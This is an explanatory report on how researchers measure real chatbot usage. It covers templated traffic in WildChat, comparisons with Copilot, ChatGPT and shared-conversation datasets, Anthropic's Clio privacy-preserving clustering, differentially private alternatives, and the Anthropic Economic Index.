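| Replies from an AI character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go | 200,698 | 6.27% |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | 4.55% |
| Synthetic data that illustrate different styles of thinking | 44,020 | 1.38% |
| Descriptions of films and television series, in Russian | 33,691 | 1.05% |
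| A decision on whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | 0.78% |
| Questions and answers about a passage, in Vietnamese | 21,045 | 0.66% |
| Labels for names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 | 0.57% |
| Recipe ingredients in a standard format | 17,099 | 0.53% |
| Translations of recipes from English to French | 15,589 | 0.49% |
| Summaries of job advertisements | 14,185 | 0.44% |

Hicke and Tomlinson think their definition misses a lot of automated use. It can't catch a short template, because the part that changes will fall within the first 500 characters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses WildChat to test explanations of models' behaviour, applies a looser rule, grouping prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group.

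A third method, used in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, drops a conversation if its first message contains any run of seven words that appears more than 100 times in the dataset. This removed 36 per cent of the English conversations in the first release (from 474,405 to 301,396) and 76 per cent of those that were new in WildChat-4.8M (from 1,016,665 to 247,830). The rule probably removes too much, since many people begin a prompt with the seven words "I want you to act as a". Still, the much larger share removed from the newer material confirms that repetition had become much more common.

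The scripts also make the user counts unreliable. The full WildChat-4.8M has 4.6 times as many conversations as the first release but 13 times as many users, counted by IP address. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the share of conversations from returning users dropped sharply during the spikes. The most likely explanation is that some scripts sent their requests from many addresses. Many of the 2.6 million "users", most of whom have only one conversation, may therefore not be separate people. Allowing only one conversation per user works reasonably well for the fiction in the first release, but in the later data it could count a single script as thousands of people.

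Removing the addresses with the most conversations can also remove genuine heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses with more than 161 conversations, or linked to more than three countries, states or languages, because several people might be sharing them. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public version. The same rule would exclude, for example, a real person who wrote 900 stories from one address.

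Removing the templates reduced the spikes by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and users were still far above their earlier levels. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore used only the data from before September 2024 in their main analysis. This is sensible for studying how people chat, but it discards eleven months of data and most of the conversations with newer models. It also keeps the Midjourney template, the only one of the ten largest templates that was mainly active before the cutoff. A researcher who cuts the data by date should still limit the number of copies of each template.

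Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, kept the later months and removed the two largest templates instead. They had drawn about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, and then had a model rate how skilfully each user worked with the AI. The Midjourney template, which went viral in 2023, made up 16 per cent of their sample but under 5 per cent of the whole public version. This is partly because they gave every month equal weight, while most of the dataset comes from the later months.

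The two templates also created misleading trends. The model rated nearly all the Midjourney users as moderately skilled, so when that template fell out of use in 2024, it looked as if moderately skilled users were disappearing. The Blockman Go conversations, which all date from April to July 2025, produced a sudden rise in the least skilled group. Someone measuring novelty by month could easily make the same mistake and conclude that people's requests had become more or less familiar when only one script had started or stopped.

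Potts and Sudhof think there is no single answer to whether such conversations belong in the data, since real services receive traffic like this. When measuring novelty, it would help to score the fixed part of each template once and the inserted text separately. The same instructions for checking job advertisements appear 24,949 times, but the advertisements may all be different, and some will be newer than the corpus. These conversations are also a rare public example of API-like traffic, but they come from people who automated a free chatbot, and companies that pay for an API may send it very different work.

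## How public chat logs compare with other samples of users

Researchers can find WildChat's scripts and heaviest writers in the log itself. To learn whether its users are typical, they need a sample from another service, labeled the same way. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in this way.

The study's Copilot data come from the English-language interface between April and September 2024. They include a daily sample of 175,061 conversations and every conversation of 11,905 people sampled by activity level. The levels are low (1 to 10 active days), middle (11 to 25) and high (26 or more).

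GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each conversation with one of nine intents and one of thirty domains. The intent is what the user wanted done, such as a factual look-up, a translation or a new piece of text. The domain is the subject, such as gaming or law and politics. When comparing the activity groups, Hicke and Tomlinson weighted every person equally, and each of that person's active days equally.

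### Measuring the gap between WildChat and Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson summarised the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two lists of shares are. If p_i and q_i are the shares of category i in the two samples, and m_i is the average of p_i and q_i, the divergence is

D = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two samples, draws a conversation from it and reveals only the conversation's category. D is how much information, in bits, the category gives on average about which sample was chosen. It is 0 if the two samples have the same mix of categories and 1 if they share no category.

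For example, suppose writing makes up 60 per cent of one sample and 20 per cent of the other. The midpoint is 0.4 for writing and 0.6 for everything else. The first sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6), or about 0.117. The second is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.132. Their average is about 0.12 bits.

Hicke and Tomlinson report that WildChat differs from low-activity Copilot users by 0.34 on intent and 0.28 on domain. It is closer to high-activity users, at 0.26 and 0.19. These values are apparently on a different scale from the formula above. The published domain shares for low-activity users of the two services give a divergence of about 0.12 bits, and 0.28 is close to the square root of that divergence calculated with natural logarithms, which is usually called the Jensen–Shannon distance. The two-category example comes to 0.29 on that scale, about the same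 as the domain gap between WildChat and low-activity Copilot users.

The shares for individual domains are more informative:

| Domain (% of conversations) | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Engineering and design | 6.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
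| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Home and auto | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Creative writing alone accounts for over 40 per cent of the divergence between the two low-activity groups, and programming for about 14 per cent.

The domain shares also limit how much the wrong mix could distort a novelty estimate. About 32 per cent of conversations would have to change domain to turn the low-activity Copilot mix into the low-activity WildChat mix. If every domain had an average novelty between 0.1 and 0.4, the difference in mix could change the overall average by at most 0.32 × 0.3, or just under 0.1. It would change by that much only if every domain more common in WildChat scored 0.4 and all the others scored 0.1. This limit doesn't apply to differences within a domain, such as WildChat's programmers asking more ordinary questions than programmers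 elsewhere.

### Whether WildChat over-represents heavy users

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat has too many "power" users, and the table partly supports this. Heavy Copilot users ask less about travel, home repairs and consumer electronics than light users do, and WildChat's users ask about them even less. But heavy Copilot users ask more about health and engineering than light users do, while WildChat's users ask less about both than either group.

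Heavy use also can't explain the largest gap, in creative writing. A sample of only high-activity Copilot users would have a share of 6.4 per cent, less than a third of WildChat's. WildChat seems to have attracted people who wanted a chatbot to write stories or code, many of whom may have used it only once.

Within WildChat, activity makes much less difference. Programming's share falls slightly, from 14.5 per cent in the low-activity group to 13.1 per cent in the high-activity group, and creative writing's falls from 21.6 to 14.9 per cent. WildChat's occasional users may resemble its regular ones, or the similarity may be an artefact of identifying people by IP address, whereas Microsoft uses logins and cookies. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. A heavy user whose address changes every day is counted as many light users, which makes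 the low-activity group look more like the high-activity group than it should. This error does not affect comparisons that pool all of WildChat's conversations, because they do not depend on who sent each one.

Copilot's low-activity group has about as many people active on ten days as on one, because the researchers sampled each activity level equally, while most of WildChat's low-activity users appear only once. Matching the two groups more closely would probably widen the gap, since people active on one day should be the least like heavy users.

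If a log contains too many heavy users, keeping only each person's first conversation will not correct the bias, because people who went on to use Copilot heavily were already using it differently at the start.

The labels are another source of error. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their instructions from earlier work that compared GPT-4's labels with labels people had agreed on. Cohen's kappa was 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for domain, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini may do worse. If it makes the same mistakes at the same rates in both samples, the mistakes can only make the two mixes look more alike. They could create a false gap only if they differed between the samples, perhaps because WildChat has more languages and longer prompts.

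The Copilot sample is also an unusual one to compare with WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024, because they wanted to follow people from their first conversation. This excluded established users, who may have resembled WildChat's users more. Copilot was also attached to a search engine, and in the first ten days 5.3 per cent of conversations were attempts to reach a website, for example by typing "facebook". WildChat's users almost never did this.

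Microsoft's researchers found that people treated Copilot as a productivity tool on desktop computers but more as a conversational partner on phones, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025). A 2024 sample from Bing therefore describes only one part of Copilot's use at one time.

A separate comparison supports the finding that WildChat contains far more writing. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) used the same GPT-4o classifier to find writing tasks in WildChat and Bing Copilot, considering only English conversations with at least two user messages. The classifier identified writing tasks in about 42 per cent of these conversations in WildChat's first release (68,000 of 160,000) and about 9 per cent on Bing Copilot (250,000 of 2.8 million).

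Yet people on both services behaved much the same way once they were writing. Mysore and colleagues sorted follow-up messages into types, such as rewording the request, asking for more versions or changing the style, and looked for types that often occurred together. Rewording the request was the pattern that explained the most variation on both services, about 14.5 per cent in each. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reweight novelty scores from WildChat with shares from elsewhere. But the study compared what people did after the first answer, and two requests can lead to the same kinds of follow-up even if one is about a famous film and the other about an unpublished report.

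### The same log under different classifiers

Estimates of how much of WildChat is writing vary widely:

| Study | What counts as writing | Share of WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Assisted or creative writing, judged from the first message of English conversations | 61.9% |
| Mysore and colleagues | Writing tasks in English conversations with at least two user messages | About 42% |
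| Hicke and Tomlinson, by intent | Generating or modifying text | 22.8%, rising to 55.3% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, by domain | Creative or professional writing, low-activity users | 22.6% |

Zhao and colleagues used a small model trained to copy GPT-4's labels. The samples and counting methods also differ, as they did for coding, so the classifier is not the only reason for the gaps.

Much of the disagreement about writing comes from how it is defined. Hicke and Tomlinson sort conversations into domains by subject, so a CV belongs under jobs and an advertisement under marketing, although both are writing tasks. Their classifier's definition of "professional writing" covers academic texts such as essays and theses, which helps explain why only 1.0 per cent of conversations fell under it.

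Estimates of WildChat's writing share differ by up to 39 percentage points. WildChat's share differs from Copilot's by only 18 points when both are measured using Hicke and Tomlinson's domains. Comparing Zhao and colleagues' figure for WildChat with a Copilot figure from another study could therefore be seriously misleading.

Two studies are easier to compare if they use the same list of categories, but a gap of a few percentage points between them could still come entirely from using different models to sort the conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* had three language models sort 200 conversations by the scheme that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Agreement between each pair of models, measured by kappa, was 0.75 to 0.80 for three broad intents, 0.58 to 0.69 for seven topics, and 0.54 to 0.62 for 24 narrower categories.

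### WildChat's Australian users and ChatGPT as a whole

ChatGPT is a more natural comparison for WildChat than Copilot is, since WildChat and ChatGPT both use OpenAI's models. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M with Australian IP addresses into OpenAI's categories. It then compares the results with Signals, OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT use worldwide.

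| Measure | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| "Doing": asking for a finished output | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| "Asking": seeking information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect a local style of use, but warn that the make-up of WildChat could also explain them. Their data fit the second explanation better. They drew 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and in all four the work-related share was higher than ChatGPT's 37.3 per cent: 40.9 per cent in the United Kingdom, 51.0 in the United States, 53.0 in Canada and 83.8 in China. Australians may still use ChatGPT more for work than the British do, but the make-up of WildChat probably raises the work-related share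 in every country.

An Australian IP address doesn't always mean the user is Australian. Persian accounts for 11.3 per cent of the conversations from Australian IP addresses and Yoruba for 3.1 per cent, far more than their shares of speakers in Australia. Some of these conversations may come from people abroad who connected through Australian servers, or from a few very active users. Only 1,288 of the conversations, about 3 per cent, clearly involve something Australian, such as a local law, company or school.

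Self-expression, which includes small talk and role-play, rose from under 10 per cent in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60 per cent in June 2025. Ma and colleagues think people may have become comfortable using ChatGPT for more personal matters. But they don't mention filtering out templated traffic, and WildChat's largest template, which had the model reply as a chatty game character, was active during part of the rise. The template could explain only some of the increase, because the share had already reached 34 per cent in January, before the template appeared.

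Differences in method may also account for part of the gap with ChatGPT. The two sets of figures may cover different periods, and Ma and colleagues did not recheck the classifiers on WildChat. Still, the gap in "doing" is 35 points and fits what is known about the site. Someone who goes looking for a free chatbot probably has a task in mind, and scripts are nearly always written for one. People who already have ChatGPT on their phones can ask it anything that comes to mind.

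WildChat differs from Copilot most obviously in its larger share of writing. That share looks fairly similar to ChatGPT's, at least among Australians, but WildChat has a smaller share of questions and requests for advice than ChatGPT does.

### Conversations that people chose to share

People whose conversations appear in WildChat agreed in advance that researchers could publish whatever they typed. Users of ChatGPT and most of its competitors can create a public link to a conversation afterwards. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations shared this way from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 72 per cent came from ChatGPT.

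The researchers found the links through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of web pages. The sample therefore includes only conversations that users shared and whose links the archive had recorded. Links that people sent only to friends or colleagues are much less likely to be in the archive. Either condition could explain why Japanese is the second most common language, with 18.0 per cent of conversations, although Japan accounts for under 2 per cent of the IP addresses in WildChat's first release.

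Shared conversations are longer, averaging 4.62 turns compared with 1.61 in the public version of WildChat-4.8M. They also contain less material that people might be embarrassed to publish. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05 per cent in WildChat's first release.

User messages average 135 tokens in ShareChat and 1,993 in WildChat-4.8M. Scripts that paste in documents probably account for much of this difference, since the average in WildChat's first release was 296. People may also avoid sharing conversations that contain a contract or an internal report.

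The topics differ from those in WildChat too. Among ShareChat's ChatGPT messages, 34.2 per cent sought information and only 10.6 per cent asked for writing. Writing makes up 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT use worldwide under the same scheme. People may have less reason to share a cover letter than an interesting answer. Labelling errors could also account for part of the shortfall in writing. Yan and colleagues' classifier matched agreed human labels on 82 of 100 test messages and, averaged across the five services, put 19.0 per cent of messages under "other or unknown".

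The results also show that what people ask depends strongly on the product. On Perplexity, which is built around web search, 63.3 per cent of the shared messages sought information, almost twice the share on ChatGPT. This supports the view that Copilot's many factual look-ups in 2024 were partly due to its link with Bing.

Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat and WildChat have different biases and that researchers should use them together. ShareChat avoids the observer effect because its users were not writing for a research project, but they saw the whole conversation before deciding to publish it. That choice favors some conversations over others within every topic, so reweighting the topics cannot correct this bias.

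### Effects on measured novelty

How a dataset gets its conversations probably affects a novelty estimate, and the effect differs between datasets. Copilot's link to a search engine brings in short factual questions, most of which have close matches on the web, so a sample of Copilot conversations should look less novel than chatbot use in general. WildChat has too few everyday requests for advice, which probably makes it look more novel than ChatGPT's traffic. WildChat's scripts could raise or lower the estimate, depending on the text they insert.

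People tend to share conversations they think are worth showing to others, which probably raises the novelty of the conversations in ShareChat, while the lack of private documents lowers it. Shared conversations are also public web pages, so a later pretraining corpus may contain exact copies of them. Their novelty should therefore be measured against a corpus collected before the conversations took place.

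If WildChat and ShareChat gave similar novelty scores for the same kind of request, the agreement would be better evidence than either score alone, because people came to be included in the two datasets in such different ways. But people in both datasets knew or decided that their conversations would be public, so both could lack private material even if their scores agreed closely.

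## Clio: how Anthropic summarises private conversations

Anthropic built Clio to publish summaries of private conversations instead of their text. Tamkin and colleagues described the system in December 2024, and Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### From a conversation to a category

Suppose a beekeeper in Norwich pastes three years of notes about her eleven hives into Claude and asks for a spreadsheet formula to predict when each hive will need mite treatment.

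Her conversation first has to enter the sample. For their general results, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, so long and short ones were equally likely to be chosen. For their comparison of languages, they drew Claude's replies at random, which made long conversations more likely to be chosen, and then removed duplicates from the same conversation. Shares from the two analyses are therefore not strictly comparable.

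Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, then reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The answer must be in English and at most two sentences long, with no names, places or other proper nouns. The beekeeper's conversation might become "The task is to create a spreadsheet formula that schedules parasite treatment for beehives." This summary omits her notes, the part of the conversation least likely to resemble anything on the web.

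An embedding model turns the summary into 768 numbers, and k-means uses them to group it with similar summaries. Tamkin and colleagues say there can be many thousands of clusters, but they withhold the exact figures because these could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. The beekeeper's request might join a cluster of requests for help with farm and garden records.

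A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre, and writes a name that fits the first set but not the second. Zheng and colleagues used the prompts nearest each cluster's centre, which represent the cluster less well than a random draw.

Finally, Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicate proposals, assigns each cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to read. The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each step,

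n_l / n_{l−1} = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

where n_l is the target number of categories at level l, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the factor is 0.1 and the middle level has 100 categories. The beekeeper's request might end up under "data analysis and visualization".

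The top level can be very broad. In a run on WildChat, one user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. These requests were in separate clusters at the bottom level but in the same top-level category, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An average novelty score for that category would be a poor guide to how novel either kind of request is.

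### The privacy rules and their tests

Tamkin and colleagues use four layers of privacy protection. They instruct the model to leave private details out of the conversation summaries, and then give it the same instruction for the cluster names and descriptions. They discard any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. In a final audit, a model rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (entirely general). They keep only clusters that score at least 3, which means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

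The paper does not give the minimum number of conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds only that each result must represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". Outsiders therefore can't calculate how rare a kind of request has to be to be left out of the results.

To test the layers, the researchers ran the auditing model on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations and 1.5 per cent of the summaries. It scored nearly all the cluster descriptions 5 for privacy and none 3 or lower. On a separate set of 1,237 examples with known answers, the auditor was right 98 per cent of the time. But the auditor and the models that wrote the summaries are all versions of Claude, so they could miss the same kinds of detail.

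Outsiders have since tested how well Clio protects privacy. In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic planned to release. They failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio and found that an attacker who plants conversations in the sample can sometimes extract another user's private details. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system.

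In response to the Imperial College finding, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This should make the summaries safer, but future releases will also show fewer uncommon uses.

### How accurate the categories are

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's steps by hand. In a random sample of 100 conversations, reviewers judged 93 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

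To test the whole system, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the categories. The researchers then gave Claude the 20 category names and had it assign each cluster to one. This put 94 per cent of conversations in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent in Georgian to 95.4 per cent in English. Accuracy was 84 per cent on another artificial set, about harmful subjects.

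This is good evidence that Clio can estimate the shares of broad categories, but weaker evidence about unusual requests. Claude invented the test conversations to fit categories chosen in advance, so few were probably as odd or as hard to classify as the strangest real ones. The model also received the correct list of categories at the end, whereas in normal use it has to devise its own.

Anthropic is more cautious about cluster sizes in the 2026 appendix. It warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is. It also estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each conversation can belong to only one cluster.

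### What people used Claude for

The general results come from one million conversations between 17 and 24 October 2024. They cover individual users on the Free and Pro plans. The sample excludes Team and Enterprise customers, API traffic and customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. Willison, a software developer, lists the shares of the ten largest categories on his blog:

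| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile app development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
| Advanced AI and machine-learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps and cloud infrastructure (running software and servers) | 3.9% |
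| Digital marketing and search-engine optimisation | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 3.5% |

The categories for app development, AI and infrastructure add up to 20.3 per cent, so software work was about twice as common as the largest single category suggests. The whole list covers 61.2 per cent of conversations, and the remaining 38.8 per cent fell into smaller categories. Later studies of Claude use other categories and samples, and their shares differ.

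Tamkin and colleagues found thousands of smaller clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". The strawberry question was also popular on Chatbot Arena, and its appearance in Claude conversations shows that people test models on ordinary chat services too. Small clusters are not necessarily novel, since the web has plenty of text about dreams and crosswords.

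The comparison of languages used 2,281,911 conversations from 24 October to 13 November 2024. For each cluster, the researchers divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample. For example, if Japanese made up 2 per cent of the sample and 6 per cent of a cluster, the ratio would be 3. The topic would then be three times as common in Japanese conversations as in the whole sample, though it could still be rare in both.

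Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for elderly people. Economic theory, anime and manga were also more common in languages other than English. These findings cover only topics. Because Clio writes every summary in English, a question in Georgian and the same question in English can end up in the same cluster, even if the pretraining corpus contains far less Georgian text. A study of novelty would therefore need to score the original wording.

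Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the two public logs and found that requests for Midjourney image prompts made up most of one of WildChat's largest categories. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models could or would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Both findings fit the templates that other researchers have found in those logs.

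A more recent project gives direct evidence that methods developed on a public log can fail on private traffic. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's casual and creative conversations. A novelty measure tested only on WildChat could have the same problem.

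### What happens to rare requests

The rule against small clusters removes the requests that are most likely to be novel. If the minimum were 100 conversations, a type of request would have to make up at least 1 in 10,000 conversations to form its own cluster in a sample of one million, or 1 in 2,500 in a sample of 250,000. On a service that handled a million conversations a day, a type of request could occur 50 times a day (1 in 20,000) and still be too rare to form its own cluster in either sample.

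Clio's minimum number of accounts per cluster keeps one person's habit from looking like a popular use. The WildChat user who wrote more than 900 stories could easily have filled a cluster alone, but Clio would discard that cluster because it came from only one account. The minimum also removes real traffic, so the published clusters don't represent every conversation equally.

Most one-off requests are probably absorbed into larger groups rather than deleted. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one usually joins the nearest large group and takes on its name. In the 2026 studies, Anthropic also merged clusters that were too small to publish, even if they covered different activities. Counting the conversations removed by the minimums would therefore not show how many unusual requests the summaries hide.

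One defence of the rules is that the rarest requests are the hardest to publish safely. A request that nobody else makes can identify the person who made it, even if it contains no name. The beekeeper's neighbours might recognise a detailed description of her hives. This is a strong reason for Anthropic not to describe rare requests, but it doesn't make the published categories a better sample of them.

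The remaining clusters cover most traffic, which may be enough for estimating an average. Suppose the deleted clusters hold 2 per cent of conversations, with an average novelty of 0.9, while the rest average 0.15. The true average is 0.165, so leaving out the deleted clusters causes an error of only 0.015. The share of highly unusual requests is much more sensitive to the deletion. If 1 per cent of the remaining conversations and half of the deleted ones exceed some high cutoff, the true share is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 2 per cent, while an estimate from the published clusters would be 1 per cent.

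Anthropic has also used Clio to look for uses it had not foreseen. It did so before the 2024 US elections and after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. In these safety runs, staff switch off the cluster minimums and the final audit, and can trace results back to individual accounts. The runs should therefore miss fewer rare uses than the public summaries do, but only a few authorised employees can see the results.

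Unforeseen uses aren't necessarily rare or novel. In one safety run, staff found a network of accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. The network stood out because many accounts had made similar requests. Such keywords are also common on the web, so the use wasn't novel.

The safety work found that Anthropic's automatic safety filters had wrongly flagged ordinary requests involving job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Both kinds of text are common on the web, so a system can mishandle an input that has a low novelty score.

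### Differentially private alternatives

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what gets published. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

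and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise.

The definition itself makes it very unlikely that a one-off request will be reported. Suppose a topic can appear in the output only if some conversation mentions it, and only one does. The probability that the topic appears is 0 without that conversation, so with it the probability is at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ, which might be one in a million. If ε = 1 and δ is one in a million, applying the inequality once for each added conversation shows that a topic needs at least 14 conversations to have an even chance of appearing.

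The existing evidence suggests that this loses more of the tail than a fixed minimum of 100, although in principle it could lose less. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private counterpart to Clio built at Google. The system adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and counts the members, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each conversation in a sample, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model then writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations.

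The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio it could recover:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No noise | No noise | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. Even the high setting gives a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Its total ε is 5 with the noise for cluster sizes and the keyword list included, so adding one conversation could multiply the probability of a result by up to e^5, or about 150.

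Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which produces fewer useful centres as the noise increases. They could not tell which topics disappeared, but small ones are the most likely, since a small group has little influence on where a noisy centre falls. The simplified Clio apparently had no minimum cluster size, unlike the real Clio, which would have missed some of these topics too. But the real Clio would have to discard most of its topics to do as badly as Urania at the medium or high setting, so Urania probably loses considerably more of the small topics.

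The descriptions also become vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because its keyword list did not include "Russian". Yet a model judging the summaries preferred Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

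A small privacy test checked whether the summaries revealed that a dataset of about 100 artificial conversations included a sensitive one. A detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 runs for each case, a gap that small could easily be chance. Urania's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust it, although the guarantee protects single conversations, not a person's whole chat history. Protecting whole users would probably require more noise and lose more rare topics.

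Google has since applied Urania to prompts for its image generator, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Newer methods may lose less detail, but *SHIP* (2026) compares several of them and describes the usual approach as releasing only the categories that survive a private selection step. The limit on one-off topics applies to any method with this guarantee.

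A provider could avoid much of the problem by counting unusual requests without describing them. Before summarising anything, it would score how much each conversation differs from a training corpus, then publish only the number that exceeded a cutoff. The beekeeper's request would be counted with thousands of unrelated ones from other people, so the total would easily pass a minimum size. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would typically change that total by only one or two conversations.

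Anthropic's system could already do part of this. In the 2026 studies, researchers could request measures that ordinary software calculates from each conversation and get the results as tallies. Claude's pretraining corpus is private, so Anthropic would have to run the search itself or use a public corpus instead. Asking Claude how unusual each conversation is would be less reliable, because Anthropic has found that Claude gives a judgement even when a conversation offers little basis for one.

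## The Anthropic Economic Index: task shares in Claude chats and API traffic

Clio creates new categories each time it runs, so its results from different months are hard to compare. Since early 2025 Anthropic has also sorted Claude traffic by a fixed list of job tasks, and it publishes each task's share in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The list comes from O*NET, which describes nearly 20,000 tasks across the US economy.

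### From a conversation to a job task

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude arrange the 19,530 O*NET tasks as a tree because the full list was too long to fit into one prompt. The tree had 12 very broad tasks at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the O*NET tasks at the bottom.

In one of the Index's example prompts, a user's Python script for data analysis keeps producing an error. A small model first checks whether the conversation is relevant to any occupation. This one is, so Claude picks the best of the 12 top-level tasks, presumably the one about information technology. It then picks a middle-level task, perhaps "Program and debug computer systems and machinery", and finally an O*NET task, such as modifying existing software to correct errors. The conversation adds one to the count for that task. If several occupations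 share the task, each gets an equal fraction of the count.

A conversation can count towards an occupation's tasks even if the user does not have that job. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own meals counts towards the tasks of dietitians. Of the conversations that passed the first step, 23 per cent had nothing to do with work, but most of those still matched an O*NET task.

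The researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, all from users who had sent Anthropic feedback. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3 per cent at the top level, 91.3 per cent at the middle level and 86 per cent at the level of O*NET tasks. Counting accounts instead of conversations barely changed the shares of the main occupational groups. At least for groups this broad, heavy users therefore seem to distort Claude's figures much less than WildChat's, where a few of them greatly increased fiction's share.

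### What the samples include

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added API traffic to the series in September 2025. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) followed in January, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) in March. Another report came out in June.

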